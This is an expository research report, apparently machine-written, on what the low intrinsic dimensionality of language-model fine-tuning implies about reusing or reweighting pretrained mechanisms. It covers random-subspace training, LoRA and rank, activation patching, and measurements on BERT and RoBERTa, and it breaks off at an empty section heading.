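# Low intrinsic dimensionality of language model fine-tuning as evidence that existing mechanisms are reweighted

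## What fine-tuning changes, and three things "reuse" can mean

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into something more specific, such as a classifier, a chat assistant or a solver of mathematics problems. A language model has hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, often many billions. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them, but far fewer are often enough. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, adapted RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of such numbers, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. They let training choose only about 200 numbers and still reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning.

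The claim that an ability was already in the model before fine-tuning can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. One argument for the claim starts from the small size of the update. Two hundred numbers fit in less than a kilobyte, and no one knows how to write down the rules for recognising an English paraphrase in so little space. According to this argument, the ability must have been there beforehand, and fine-tuning can only have switched it on or turned it up. If so, someone who thoroughly understood the original model would find nothing new in the fine-tuned one.

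### Weights, training and the update

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The numbers that determine those probabilities are the model's parameters, or weights. Most of them are in weight matrices, rectangular grids of numbers by which the model multiplies its internal signals. As *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains in plain language, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines. The list at one layer and one token position is an activation, and unlike the weights, it depends on the text. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at a single position.

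Developers first pretrain a model, starting from random weights and adjusting them over a vast quantity of text so that the model predicts the next token better. The resulting pretrained model, or base model, can continue a text but does not consistently answer a prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with unrelated scraps of web text. A fine-tuned model given the same words named the president, added his dates in office and stopped.

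Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining objective but changes the text, so the model learns to predict example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the grader can be an automatic checker that compares the final number with the known solution or runs the program against tests, and the score is often one or zero.

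Whichever method the developers choose, they end with a second set of weights of the same shape as the first. The update is the difference between the two, taken number by number:

update = fine-tuned weights − pretrained weights

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls this difference a task vector and notes that adding it back to the pretrained weights gives exactly the fine-tuned model. The update contains everything fine-tuning changed, but it works only in combination with the particular weights it modifies. Any short description of the update is therefore relative to that base model, which the talk of "200 numbers" can hide.

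### What a mechanism is, and how to test for one

A mechanism, or circuit, is a set of components inside the model that together carry out an identifiable computation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple example. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an attention head in an early layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" also contains information about "cat". At the final "cat", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses that information to attend to "sat" and raises its probability as the next token. Together, the two heads implement the rule that whatever followed a token last time will probably follow it again. Because the rule does not depend on which tokens are involved, Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running models on repeated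 sequences of random tokens, where no memorised phrase could help.

This kind of explanation is a causal claim, and researchers test it by intervening on the model. The blunt way is ablation, which switches a component off by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many texts. If the two heads are responsible for continuing a repeated random sequence, the model should get worse at this without them.

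Activation patching is more selective than zeroing a component, which removes everything the component was carrying, relevant or not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are in English and concern a building's location, so the comparison does not identify components that handle only those shared features.

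Copying activity from a working run into a failing one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later layer recognises the combination. Damaging either one breaks the completion. But if the failing run uses a prompt of random words, restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, while restoring the head's output does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who ran only the restoring experiment would therefore miss the head. The damaging experiment can also mislead, because some models have backup heads that take over part of the job when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can make an important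 component look less important than it is.

To study fine-tuning, researchers copy activations between models instead of between prompts. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced this method as cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Both models read the same text, and the researcher copies a component's activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model's run. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that, unlike in ordinary patching, the input stays fixed, so any change in the output comes from the difference between the models. If the base model improves, the copied activations carry part of what fine-tuning added, and the rest of the base model can use it.

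Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, copy the stored activity that a model keeps for text it has already read, in both directions between the base and fine-tuned models. If the base model takes on the fine-tuned behaviour when it receives the fine-tuned model's activity, and the fine-tuned model loses the behaviour when it receives the base model's, then fine-tuning has mainly changed how the model reads the prompt, and the base model already had what it needed to act on that reading. If neither swap changes the behaviour, it depends on the weights the model uses while writing its answer, but the experiment doesn't show whether those weights strengthen an existing mechanism or implement a new one.

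Researchers can also copy weights from one model to another. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) study the tendency of models to abandon a right answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. To test whether fine-tuning builds the attention heads responsible, they replace those heads' weights in the fine-tuned model with the base model's weights. If fine-tuning built the tendency into these weights, replacing them should change the tendency.

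### Three claims

**Information reuse** is the claim that what the model needs for the task comes from the pretrained weights and not from the fine-tuning data. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give it an exact form. They take a task T and a target score δ, and define the complexity C(T, δ) as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches that score. C(T, δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program may also use a model's weights θ. The information the model holds about the task is what having the model saves:

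I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

No one can compute the shortest program, but any program that works sets an upper limit on its length, and a small update together with the code to apply it is such a program. A successful 200-number update is therefore direct evidence that the second term is low, but it does not determine the first. Reversing the letters of a word takes one line of code without a model, so a tiny update that taught a model to do it would be almost no evidence of what pretraining had stored. The argument is much stronger for tasks like paraphrase recognition, where the first term is presumably very large. Information reuse predicts that the fine-tuned model will get cases right whose answers the fine-tuning data could not have supplied. It makes no prediction about attention heads or circuits, because its definition does not refer to the model's internals.

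**Component reuse** is the claim that the fine-tuned model does the task with the same internal components, in the same roles, as the base model. A model could keep the same components but change their roles, and Prakash and colleagues investigate the two separately. In their task, the model must track which object is in which box. They ask whether the heads that do this in the base model also do it after fine-tuning, then whether each group of heads still has the same function, and then whether one step of the process accounts for the gain in accuracy. If component reuse holds, a researcher can find the relevant heads in the base model, switch off the other heads in the fine-tuned model, and keep most of its performance. It would count against the claim if the fine-tuned model relied on heads that had no part in the task before, or if the original heads now had different functions.

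**Reweighting** is the strongest of the three. It holds that fine-tuning changes only the strengths of existing mechanisms and forms no new ones. This predicts that every step of the fine-tuned model's computation already occurs in the base model on some input, and that one could imitate the fine-tuned model by running the base model and turning the output of its existing mechanisms up or down. Gupta and colleagues describe a change in "when and how strongly" models use a circuit, but a change in when a circuit is used may involve more than reweighting. Making an old mechanism respond to a new kind of prompt may take no more than a stronger version of a signal the model already had. It may also require the model to detect something it never detected before, in which case the detector is a new mechanism even if everything it triggers is old.

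Reweighting implies component reuse, and component reuse normally brings information reuse with it. Neither implication runs backwards, as an invented case shows.

### Known parts in a new computation

Suppose a base model has one mechanism that retrieves a novel's author from its title and another that retrieves a person's birthplace from their name. Each passes its result straight to the model's output, and no path leads from the first to the second. Given "The author of *Great Expectations* is", the model answers "Charles Dickens". Given "The birthplace of Charles Dickens is", it answers "Portsmouth". Given "The birthplace of the author of *Great Expectations* is", the author mechanism again produces "Charles Dickens", but the birthplace mechanism finds no person's name in the prompt and contributes nothing.

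Changing the strengths of the mechanisms cannot fix this. Strengthening the author mechanism increases the model's confidence in "Charles Dickens", and strengthening the birthplace mechanism has no effect because it has no output to amplify. But a small addition to one weight matrix could copy the author mechanism's result to the place where the birthplace mechanism reads its input. The model would then answer "Portsmouth", and it would give the author's birthplace for every other novel and writer the two mechanisms cover, including those absent from the fine-tuning data.

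Information reuse holds almost completely here, since the pretrained weights contain thousands of facts about books and people and the update only adds a connection. Component reuse holds for the two parts, which both work as they did in the base model, but the base model had no working combination of them to compare with the new one. Reweighting fails because the fine-tuned model carries out a two-step computation that the base model did not perform on any input.

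The case also shows how the tests can mislead. If a researcher copied the birthplace mechanism's activity from the fine-tuned model into the base model, the base model would answer "Portsmouth". The base model would have contributed only the last step, turning a retrieved city into an output, but the result could be mistaken for proof that it already had the whole ability. To find the new link, the researcher would have to trace the birthplace mechanism's inputs.

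The claim that fine-tuning reweights existing mechanisms is informative only if those mechanisms are computations the base model actually carries out. A defender of the claim might say that the connection existed all along with strength zero, and that training raised it to one. But by that standard all training is reweighting, including training from random weights, which also consists of changing the strengths of connections. No one would describe the outcome of that training as a reweighting of mechanisms the random network had.

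Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an experiment with this structure in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They start from a model that has learned two operations on strings of letters, f and g, and ask whether reinforcement learning can teach it to apply one to the result of the other. They present the experiment as a challenge to the view that such training does little beyond "reweighting existing reasoning strategies".

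That phrase points to another ambiguity, because much of the literature uses "reweighting" for outputs and not for mechanisms. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, analyse reinforcement learning that penalises the model for straying from its base. The ideal result of such training has a simple form. For a prompt x and an answer y,

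new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z

where R is the reward, β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Li and Liu call this elicitation when the base model could already produce the answer within a practical number of attempts, and creation when training brings answers within reach that were not. Suppose the imaginary base model guessed "Portsmouth" once in 300 attempts, because the city often turns up near the title in old articles. Raising that to nine in ten would be reweighting in Li and Liu's sense. Inside the model, training might have strengthened the lucky association, or it might have built the link between the two mechanisms. The formula is the same either way. In what follows, reweighting always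 means the claim about mechanisms.

### Two readings of a small update

One reason 200 numbers might be enough is that pretraining had already produced a mechanism that does the task, or nearly does it, and fine-tuning only had to select it. Lambert describes a looser, popular version of this idea as the elicitation view, on which fine-tuning amplifies valuable behaviours in the base model. He expects this view to remain correct only for lighter kinds of training, not for the compute-intensive reinforcement learning behind the leading models.

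The other reading is that many different small changes to the pretrained weights would solve the task. Training confined to a few hundred directions would then have a good chance of finding one. The number of directions required would reflect how common these solutions are, whether they strengthen an existing mechanism or build a new one.

Aghajanyan and colleagues use language that fits both. They define intrinsic dimension as the dimension of the smallest space in which training can reach a satisfactory solution, which is a statement about search. They then interpret it as the task's minimal description length, the number of bits needed to specify the task given the pretrained model. That sounds much more like a statement about what the model already contains.

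The readings are compatible. Solutions may be common near the pretrained weights because a mechanism already exists and many small changes would bring it into use. They may also be common because the model has plenty of useful parts and there are many ways to connect them, as with the novels. Few trainable parameters are needed in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence.

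## How intrinsic dimension is measured, and how it differs from rank

The figure of 200 numbers for recognising paraphrases comes from a method that Li, Farkhoor and colleagues first used on much smaller networks in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). They wanted a better measure of a problem's difficulty than the number of parameters in the network that solves it. All their networks started from random weights, so their results show how small the intrinsic dimension can be without earlier training. This makes the results a useful control for claims about fine-tuning.

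### Ten constraints on a thousand numbers

Their introductory example uses a list of 1,000 numbers instead of a neural network. The list is split into ten groups of 100, and the task is to choose the numbers so that the first group adds up to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. An optimiser can adjust all 1,000 numbers but has only ten conditions to meet. Within a group, one number can go up while another goes down by the same amount without changing the sum, which leaves 99 independent ways of moving. Across the ten groups, that makes 990 independent directions in which a solution remains a solution.

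Li and colleagues write the relation as

D = d + s

where D is the number of parameters, s is the dimension of the set of solutions and d is the intrinsic dimension. Here 1,000 = 10 + 990. Mathematicians call d the codimension of the solution set, meaning the number of dimensions it lacks compared with the space around it. More loosely, it is the number of things training has to get right. Those ten things are conditions on the whole list, and no particular ten of the 1,000 numbers matter more than the rest.

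### Searching in random directions

Nobody can work out the solution set of a real network with algebra, so Li and colleagues estimate its codimension by experiment. They restrict training to a random subspace, using the rule

weights = starting weights + P × z

P is a grid of random numbers with D rows and d columns. Each column is a random direction in the space of all the weights, and z is a list of d numbers that sets how far to move along each direction. The starting weights and P stay fixed. Training adjusts only z, which begins at zero so that the network begins at its starting weights. The researcher repeats the experiment with increasing values of d and notes the value at which good solutions first appear.

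The toy problem shows why this works. Moving along one random direction changes all ten sums, each by a random amount, so finding the right z means solving ten equations in d unknowns. There is almost never a solution when d is nine, almost always exactly one when d is ten, and many when d is larger. A different random P would lead to a different solution but would still need ten directions.

Suppose the space has three dimensions and the solutions form a long straight wire across it. A random line through the starting point will almost certainly miss the wire, but a random plane through that point will almost certainly cut it, provided both the plane and the wire extend far enough. The wire has dimension 1, so the intrinsic dimension is 3 − 1 = 2. Similarly, if a network has 200,000 weights and its solutions form a flat set of 199,000 dimensions, a random subspace of 1,000 dimensions will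 almost certainly meet that set, even though it has only 0.5% as many dimensions as the full space.

The number of directions, d, is informative only if the directions are random. Otherwise, a researcher could train the whole network first, draw a line from the starting weights to the finished ones, and recover the solution with a single number, the distance along that line. But specifying that line takes as many numbers as the network has weights. Random directions contain no information about the task, so whatever the trained network can do must come from the d trained numbers, the starting weights and the design of the network.

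This kind of experiment gives an upper bound on intrinsic dimension. Real solution sets are curved, and a random subspace can miss a curved set even when it has enough dimensions to meet a flat one. Training can also fail to find a solution that the subspace contains. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) point out in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks* that the success rate of training is therefore only an approximate lower bound on the chance that a solution is there. A failed run with 150 directions does not prove that 150 are too few. Aghajanyan and colleagues think the true values for their language tasks are probably much lower than those they measured.

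### Why 90%

A network's error is almost never exactly zero, so the experimenter has to decide what counts as a solution. Li and colleagues first required performance statistically indistinguishable from that of full training, but the resulting dimension varied widely. It could be nearly as large as D when the fully trained network was very well tuned, and much smaller when training in a subspace slightly improved accuracy by reducing overfitting. They settled on 90% of the fully trained network's performance and called the dimension at that threshold d90, which is less sensitive to small fluctuations in accuracy between runs.

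In an example from Aghajanyan and colleagues, full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, so d90 is the smallest number of directions in which training can reach 0.9 × 85% = 76.5%. This standard is more lenient than it may appear because it includes the accuracy achieved by guessing. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing already scores 50%. Full fine-tuning then adds 35 points, and training in the restricted set of directions needs to add only 26.5, about three quarters of the gain. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their game-playing and control tasks by shifting the reward so that its minimum is zero, but they use plain accuracy for classification.

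The threshold also changes what the number measures. When every network above 90% counts as a solution, the solutions form a thick region, which strictly speaking has codimension zero. The experiment instead measures the number of directions in which the region is narrow. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026) call this the effective codimension in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*. Both they and Larsen and colleagues have theories that predict it from the shape of the region.

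### Networks with nothing to reuse

Li and colleagues started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their first network had 199,210 parameters and was fully connected, meaning that every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. It reached the 90% threshold with about 750 random directions, or 0.4% of the parameter count. Storing the trained network requires only the 750 numbers and the two random seeds that generate the starting weights and P. These take up about 3 kilobytes, compared with 793 for the full set of weights. LeNet, a small convolutional network that applies the same filters at every position in the image, had 44,426 parameters and needed 290 directions.

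They then trained 20 fully connected networks on the same digits, with one to five hidden layers of 50 to 400 units each. The largest had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, but d90 varied only 1.33-fold, and much of that may have been noise. In terms of D = d + s, almost all the extra parameters went into s, making the solutions more redundant, while the number of constraints stayed about the same. Percentages therefore call for caution. If fine-tuning needs less than a millionth of a model's parameters, that fraction is small partly because the model is large. In these digit networks, the fraction fell as the networks grew, even though the problem was just as difficult.

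To test whether 90% on MNIST is so easy that any network with 750 parameters could manage it, Li and colleagues generated 1,000 very small networks and trained all their weights in the ordinary way. At most levels of performance, the smallest fully connected network that did as well as a large network trained in a random subspace had more parameters than the subspace had dimensions.

Li and colleagues applied a single fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image and measured intrinsic dimension again. The fully connected network still needed 750 directions, because it has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. LeNet went from 290 to 1,400, because its filters rely on nearby pixels being related and the shuffle separated those pixels. LeNet's advantage on ordinary images therefore came from its design, which made good digit classifiers easier to reach even though the untrained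 network contained no detector for a 3 or a 7. A low intrinsic dimension can thus reflect a helpful starting structure that does not yet include a mechanism for the task.

In the other experiment, Li and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 training images a random label and measured how well the network memorised them. A network with 959,610 parameters, which had needed about 750 directions for the true labels, now needed 190,000, or 3.8 per label. With a tenth of the images it needed 90,000, or 18 per label. They suggest that a network memorising many labels may build some mechanisms that serve all the labels, though they regard the interpretation as unsettled. The count rises steeply when the network has to store arbitrary information from the training set, so training in a random subspace does not produce a low count for every task. This supports reading a low count as evidence that the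 training data did not have to supply much.

Harder image problems also needed more directions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, d90 was 9,000 for a fully connected network and 2,900 for LeNet. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, a network with 1.24 million parameters did not reach the threshold even with 500,000 directions, scoring 34% compared with 55.5% under ordinary training.

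The intrinsic dimensions measured for reinforcement learning tasks are lower than one might expect. A network with 562 parameters learned to balance an inverted pendulum perfectly when only four numbers were trained. A simulated humanoid learned to walk with 700, about as many as the digit classifier needed, and the video game Pong, played from screen pixels, required 6,000 out of about a million. The figures depend on more than the task. Li and colleagues measured 25 instead of four on a similar balancing task with a different network and learning algorithm.

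None of these networks had any pretrained mechanisms, yet training four numbers was enough to balance the pendulum. So a small intrinsic dimension does not by itself show that a network could already do the task or had a dormant mechanism for it. A defender of the reuse argument can fairly reply that recognising a paraphrase is harder than balancing a pendulum, and that a randomly initialised language model would need far more than 200 directions to do it. Because this reply compares two starting points on the same task, it is a good argument for information reuse, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model uses the same components as before. A pretrained model might resemble LeNet on unshuffled digits, where the network's structure makes new solutions easy to build.

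### Random directions in a language model

To apply the method to fine-tuning, Aghajanyan and colleagues put the pretrained weights in place of the random starting weights. The obstacle was the size of P. For RoBERTa-Large and 1,000 directions, an ordinary grid of random numbers would take 1.42 terabytes of memory. They therefore used the Fastfood transform, which Li and colleagues had already used for their larger networks. It replaces the grid with a product of simple operations:

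M = H G Π H B

Reading from right to left, B flips the signs of the trained numbers at random, H mixes them, Π shuffles the results, G multiplies each by a random number, and H mixes them again. H is a Hadamard matrix, a grid of plus and minus ones whose rows are perpendicular to one another, and a computer can apply it quickly without storing it. Repeating the procedure with fresh random draws produces enough values for every weight in the model. The memory required grows with D rather than with D times d, and the combined transformation behaves much like a full grid of random numbers. Changing any trained number shifts weights throughout the model.

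The best-known figure, 207 trained numbers for RoBERTa-Large on the paraphrase task, comes from a slightly modified version of the method. For a model with m layers, this version uses m of the d trained numbers to set how strongly the random update applies to each layer, which leaves d − m for the random directions. Without this change, the same model needed 322 trained numbers.

### Dimension and rank

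Low dimension and low rank are different properties, though many discussions of fine-tuning treat them as the same. Dimension is the number of independent ways in which training may change the weights. Rank is the number of independent directions that the resulting change to a single matrix acts on. A rank-one change has the form b × aᵀ, where a and b are lists of numbers. Given an activation x, it adds a multiple of b to the output, and that multiple is the dot product of a and x.

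An update to a weight matrix can have a single trainable parameter and still have full rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has 16,777,216 entries, a random direction in weight space is a matrix of the same size filled with random numbers. Training along that direction adjusts one number, which multiplies every entry of the random matrix. A random matrix almost always has full rank, so this update acts on all 4,096 dimensions of the input and can change all 4,096 dimensions of the output.

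A rank-one update to one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,191 degrees of freedom, about forty times as many as the 200-number update to the whole of RoBERTa-Large. The vectors a and b contain 4,096 numbers each, but one of these 8,192 numbers is redundant, because doubling a and halving b gives the same matrix. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) gives the general formula for an n by n matrix of rank r, (2n − r) × r, which also comes to 8,191 here.

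| Change to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Trained numbers | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Along one random direction | 1 | generally 4,096 |
| Along 200 random directions | 200 | generally 4,096 |
| To one chosen entry | 1 | 1 |
| Learned rank-one matrix | 8,192 (one redundant) | 1 |
| Learned rank-eight matrix | 65,536 | at most 8 |
| To every entry | 16,777,216 | up to 4,096 |

The standard way to train a low-rank update is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It leaves the pretrained matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

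W = W₀ + B × A

For a square matrix of width n, A has r rows and n columns, and B has n rows and r columns. A reduces the activation to r numbers, and B turns those r numbers into a change in the output. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. If LoRA modifies L matrices of width d_model, the number of trained parameters is

2 × L × d_model × r

GPT-3, the largest model in their experiments, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. A rank-one update to two attention matrices in every layer takes 2 × 192 × 12,288 × 1, or about 4.7 million, numbers. That is a tiny fraction of the model's 175 billion parameters but still far more than 200.

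Intrinsic dimension experiments had shown that fine-tuning works in a random low-dimensional subspace, which inspired Hu and colleagues to hypothesise that the change in the weights also has a low "intrinsic rank". The earlier results do not imply this, because the updates in those experiments were mixtures of random directions and generally had full rank. They did not show whether a low-rank update would work, so LoRA's success is a separate finding. Hu and colleagues also wrote that retraining the whole model could certainly outperform a LoRA of small rank if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining text.

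Experiments can vary rank and parameter count separately. *RandLoRA* (Albert, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds up many fixed random low-rank matrices and trains only their scaling factors. This gives a full-rank update with as few trained parameters as ordinary LoRA. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, full fine-tuning did better than LoRA, and raising LoRA's rank did not close the gap. RandLoRA closed it with the same number of trained parameters as LoRA. The gap in this case was apparently due to the low rank of LoRA's update rather than a shortage of parameters.

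The terms have since become harder to distinguish. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Prasad, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of LoRA parameters that reaches a set training accuracy. For Gemma-3 4B, which has about four billion parameters, the values on school mathematics problems range from 1.5 million to 5.2 billion, depending on the style of the worked solutions in the training data. The highest value exceeds the size of the model because at full rank B and A together have more entries than the matrix they modify. These values are useful for comparing kinds of training data, as the paper does, but they are not comparable with 200 or 750, because LoRA learns its directions and the earlier method draws them at random. In the rest of this report, intrinsic dimension always means the measure based on random directions.

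### What each restriction can reveal about reuse

Training the same number of parameters can produce very different results, depending on which ones are trained. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, trained 4,096 individual weights in OLMo-1B, a 1.28-billion-parameter language model, and tested it on four-choice questions. When they picked the weights at random within one type of matrix, accuracy rose from 60.65% to 64.18% in a single run. When they picked unusually large weights, the kind whose removal can cripple the model, accuracy fell to 26.3%, close to chance. When judging evidence about reuse, we therefore have to consider which changes training was allowed to make, as well as how many.

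Random directions are independent of both the task and the pretrained weights. Successful fine-tuning in only a few hundred of them shows that good solutions are common around the base model. When the task is complex, it also supports the claim that fine-tuning reuses information already in the model. It is poor evidence about which components matter, because every trained number changes weights throughout the model at full rank, and the update can't be used to identify a particular head or layer as important.

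When the directions of a low-rank update are learned, training chooses what each modified matrix will read and write. If rank one succeeds, a very narrow change to each matrix is enough. Each new channel passes a single number per token, which is enough for a signal such as "this is a mathematics problem" but hardly enough to convey which of thousands of authors wrote a novel. Rank-one success therefore fits well with the idea that fine-tuning triggers abilities the model already has. But the learned directions need not be ones the pretrained matrix used. The direction an update reads may be a new detector, and rank-one changes in many layers can combine into a longer computation. Low rank does make the update easier to study, since a researcher can look for the inputs that activate each channel and follow what it writes.

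**Directions taken from the pretrained matrix** are the most restrictive choice. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites any matrix as a list of channels, each of which reads one direction, writes another and has a certain strength. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, describe a method called LoRA-XS that keeps only the strongest r channels and trains a small grid R between them:

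W = W₀ + U × Σ × R × Vᵀ

The columns of V are the channels' input directions, the columns of U are their output directions, and Σ contains their strengths. Morris and colleagues' own method, TinyLoRA, restricts R further, leaving only a handful of trained numbers. If training succeeds under this restriction, the directions it needed were already among the matrix's strongest. If it fails where an ordinary LoRA of the same rank succeeds, the task probably required directions that were weak or absent in the pretrained matrix.

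Even LoRA-XS can do more than reweight existing channels, so its success does not establish reweighting. With two channels, R has four entries. The two on the diagonal make the existing channels stronger or weaker, which is reweighting within this one matrix. The other two connect what one channel reads to what the other writes, a pairing the matrix did not have before. Morris and colleagues accordingly describe LoRA-XS as learning to "recombine" the matrix's dominant directions. Allowing only the diagonal entries to change would test for reweighting more directly, but a channel in one matrix is still much less than a mechanism. The induction mechanism, for example, depends on two attention heads in different layers, so no single weight matrix contains it.

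## How the dimension falls with pretraining and model size

Ordinary fine-tuning works well on a few thousand training examples, even though a network with hundreds of millions of weights could memorise them without learning anything general. Aghajanyan and colleagues used intrinsic dimension to explain this, and found that it fell as pretraining went on and tended to be lower in larger models.

Most of the models studied are small by current standards and do not write text. Google released BERT in 2018, and Facebook trained a version of it, RoBERTa, for longer on more text. Both learn by filling in words hidden from a passage. To use such a model as a classifier, developers attach a classification head, a small component that turns the model's activations into an answer such as "paraphrase" or "not a paraphrase".

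### Four models on two tasks

The figure of 207 comes from MRPC, a dataset with about 3,700 training pairs of sentences. Aghajanyan and colleagues also used QQP, which has about 363,000 training pairs of questions. For each model and dataset, they did 100 training runs with between 10 and 10,000 random directions, trying four learning rates (step sizes) for each run.

The same d trained numbers determine the changes to the classification head and to the rest of the model, so the count covers everything training can change. The head starts from random weights, so even a model with a perfect paraphrase detector would need some training to connect the detector to the right answer.

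Aghajanyan and colleagues call the version with an adjustable strength for each layer structure-aware intrinsic dimension, or SAID, and the plain version direct intrinsic dimension. These are their estimates of d90 from both:

| Model | MRPC, SAID | MRPC, direct | QQP, SAID | QQP, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
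| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

SAID gives a lower intrinsic dimension in seven of the eight comparisons and the same one in the other. It uses some of its parameters to set the strength of the change in each layer. Those parameters would not help if every layer needed changes of equal strength, so the useful changes are probably uneven across layers. This is weak evidence about individual components, since each layer contains many of them.

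Several values in the table recur, and 774, 896, 1,037, 1,200, 1,389 and 1,608 rise by about 16% from each to the next. They look like points on the grid of dimensions that the experimenters tried, so a difference of 16% may be only a step or two on that grid.

### What 90% means on MRPC

About two thirds of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a classifier that always answers "paraphrase" scores roughly 67%. RoBERTa-Large scores about 90% after full fine-tuning, which puts the threshold for d90 at 81%. If F is the full score and G is the score from always giving the more common answer, then

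share of the gain required = (0.9 × F − G) / (F − G) = (81 − 67) / (90 − 67) ≈ 61%

Training only the 207 numbers therefore gives about 60% of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing, compared with about three quarters in the earlier example, where the two answers were equally common. This means that dimensions for different tasks are not strictly comparable, and that the threshold is lenient for MRPC, the source of the most quoted figure.

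For a weak model, the threshold can fall below the score it would get by always giving the most common answer. If full fine-tuning reached only 72% on MRPC, the target would be 64.8%, which a model could meet by answering "paraphrase" every time. Its d90 would then be tiny even though it had learned almost nothing about paraphrases. This could affect measurements taken early in pretraining.

### One model measured during pretraining

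Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured d90 every 10,000 steps to see how it changed during pretraining. They trained for 200,000 steps instead of the original 500,000, with half as many passages per step. Besides MRPC and QQP, they used two datasets on whether a review is favourable (Yelp Polarity and SST-2) and two on whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and ANLI). For each checkpoint, they searched for d90 between 100 and 4 million.

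The dimension fell steadily as pretraining continued, although the pretraining objective did not use the labels in these six datasets. Easy tasks such as Yelp Polarity had lower values throughout than hard ones such as ANLI.

Each checkpoint's threshold was 90% of the score it reached after full fine-tuning. Better-pretrained checkpoints generally had higher scores, and therefore higher thresholds, but needed fewer directions to reach them. The dimension would presumably have fallen more steeply if the threshold had been the same for every checkpoint. Thresholds near or below the guessing score would also have made the early values too low, so they cannot explain the downward trend.

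A more serious concern is that Aghajanyan and colleagues did not tune the learning rates for partly trained networks. For dimensions below 10,000, they reused the best rates from their experiments on finished models, and above 10,000 they used one fixed rate. Some early checkpoints may have needed more directions partly because these rates suited them badly, which would exaggerate the fall in dimension.

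They also left out of the plot any checkpoint that did not beat the majority-class score after full fine-tuning, or for which training with SAID was unstable. Some curves therefore start at a later checkpoint, and none includes the network before pretraining, which is the comparison that matters most for the reuse argument. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make that comparison with a different measure, program length, and find that strong performance on their tasks first becomes achievable with pretrained checkpoints, not randomly initialised ones.

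Checkpoints with a lower intrinsic dimension also did better on unseen examples, and the gap between their training and test accuracy was smaller. Aghajanyan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. For n training examples, they show that with high probability

test error ≤ training error + a term that grows like √(d / n)

For RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, √(207 / 3,700) is about 0.24. With all 355 million weights in place of d, the same expression is about 310, which is too large to limit an error rate that cannot exceed 1. If we ignore the constants in the full bound, this shows how a huge model could learn from a small dataset without merely memorising it. But the bound applies only to models trained in a random subspace, and, as the paper acknowledges, nobody had shown that ordinary fine-tuning stays in one. A solution with only 207 trained numbers exists, but full fine-tuning may find a different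 one, perhaps with different internal workings.

### Larger models

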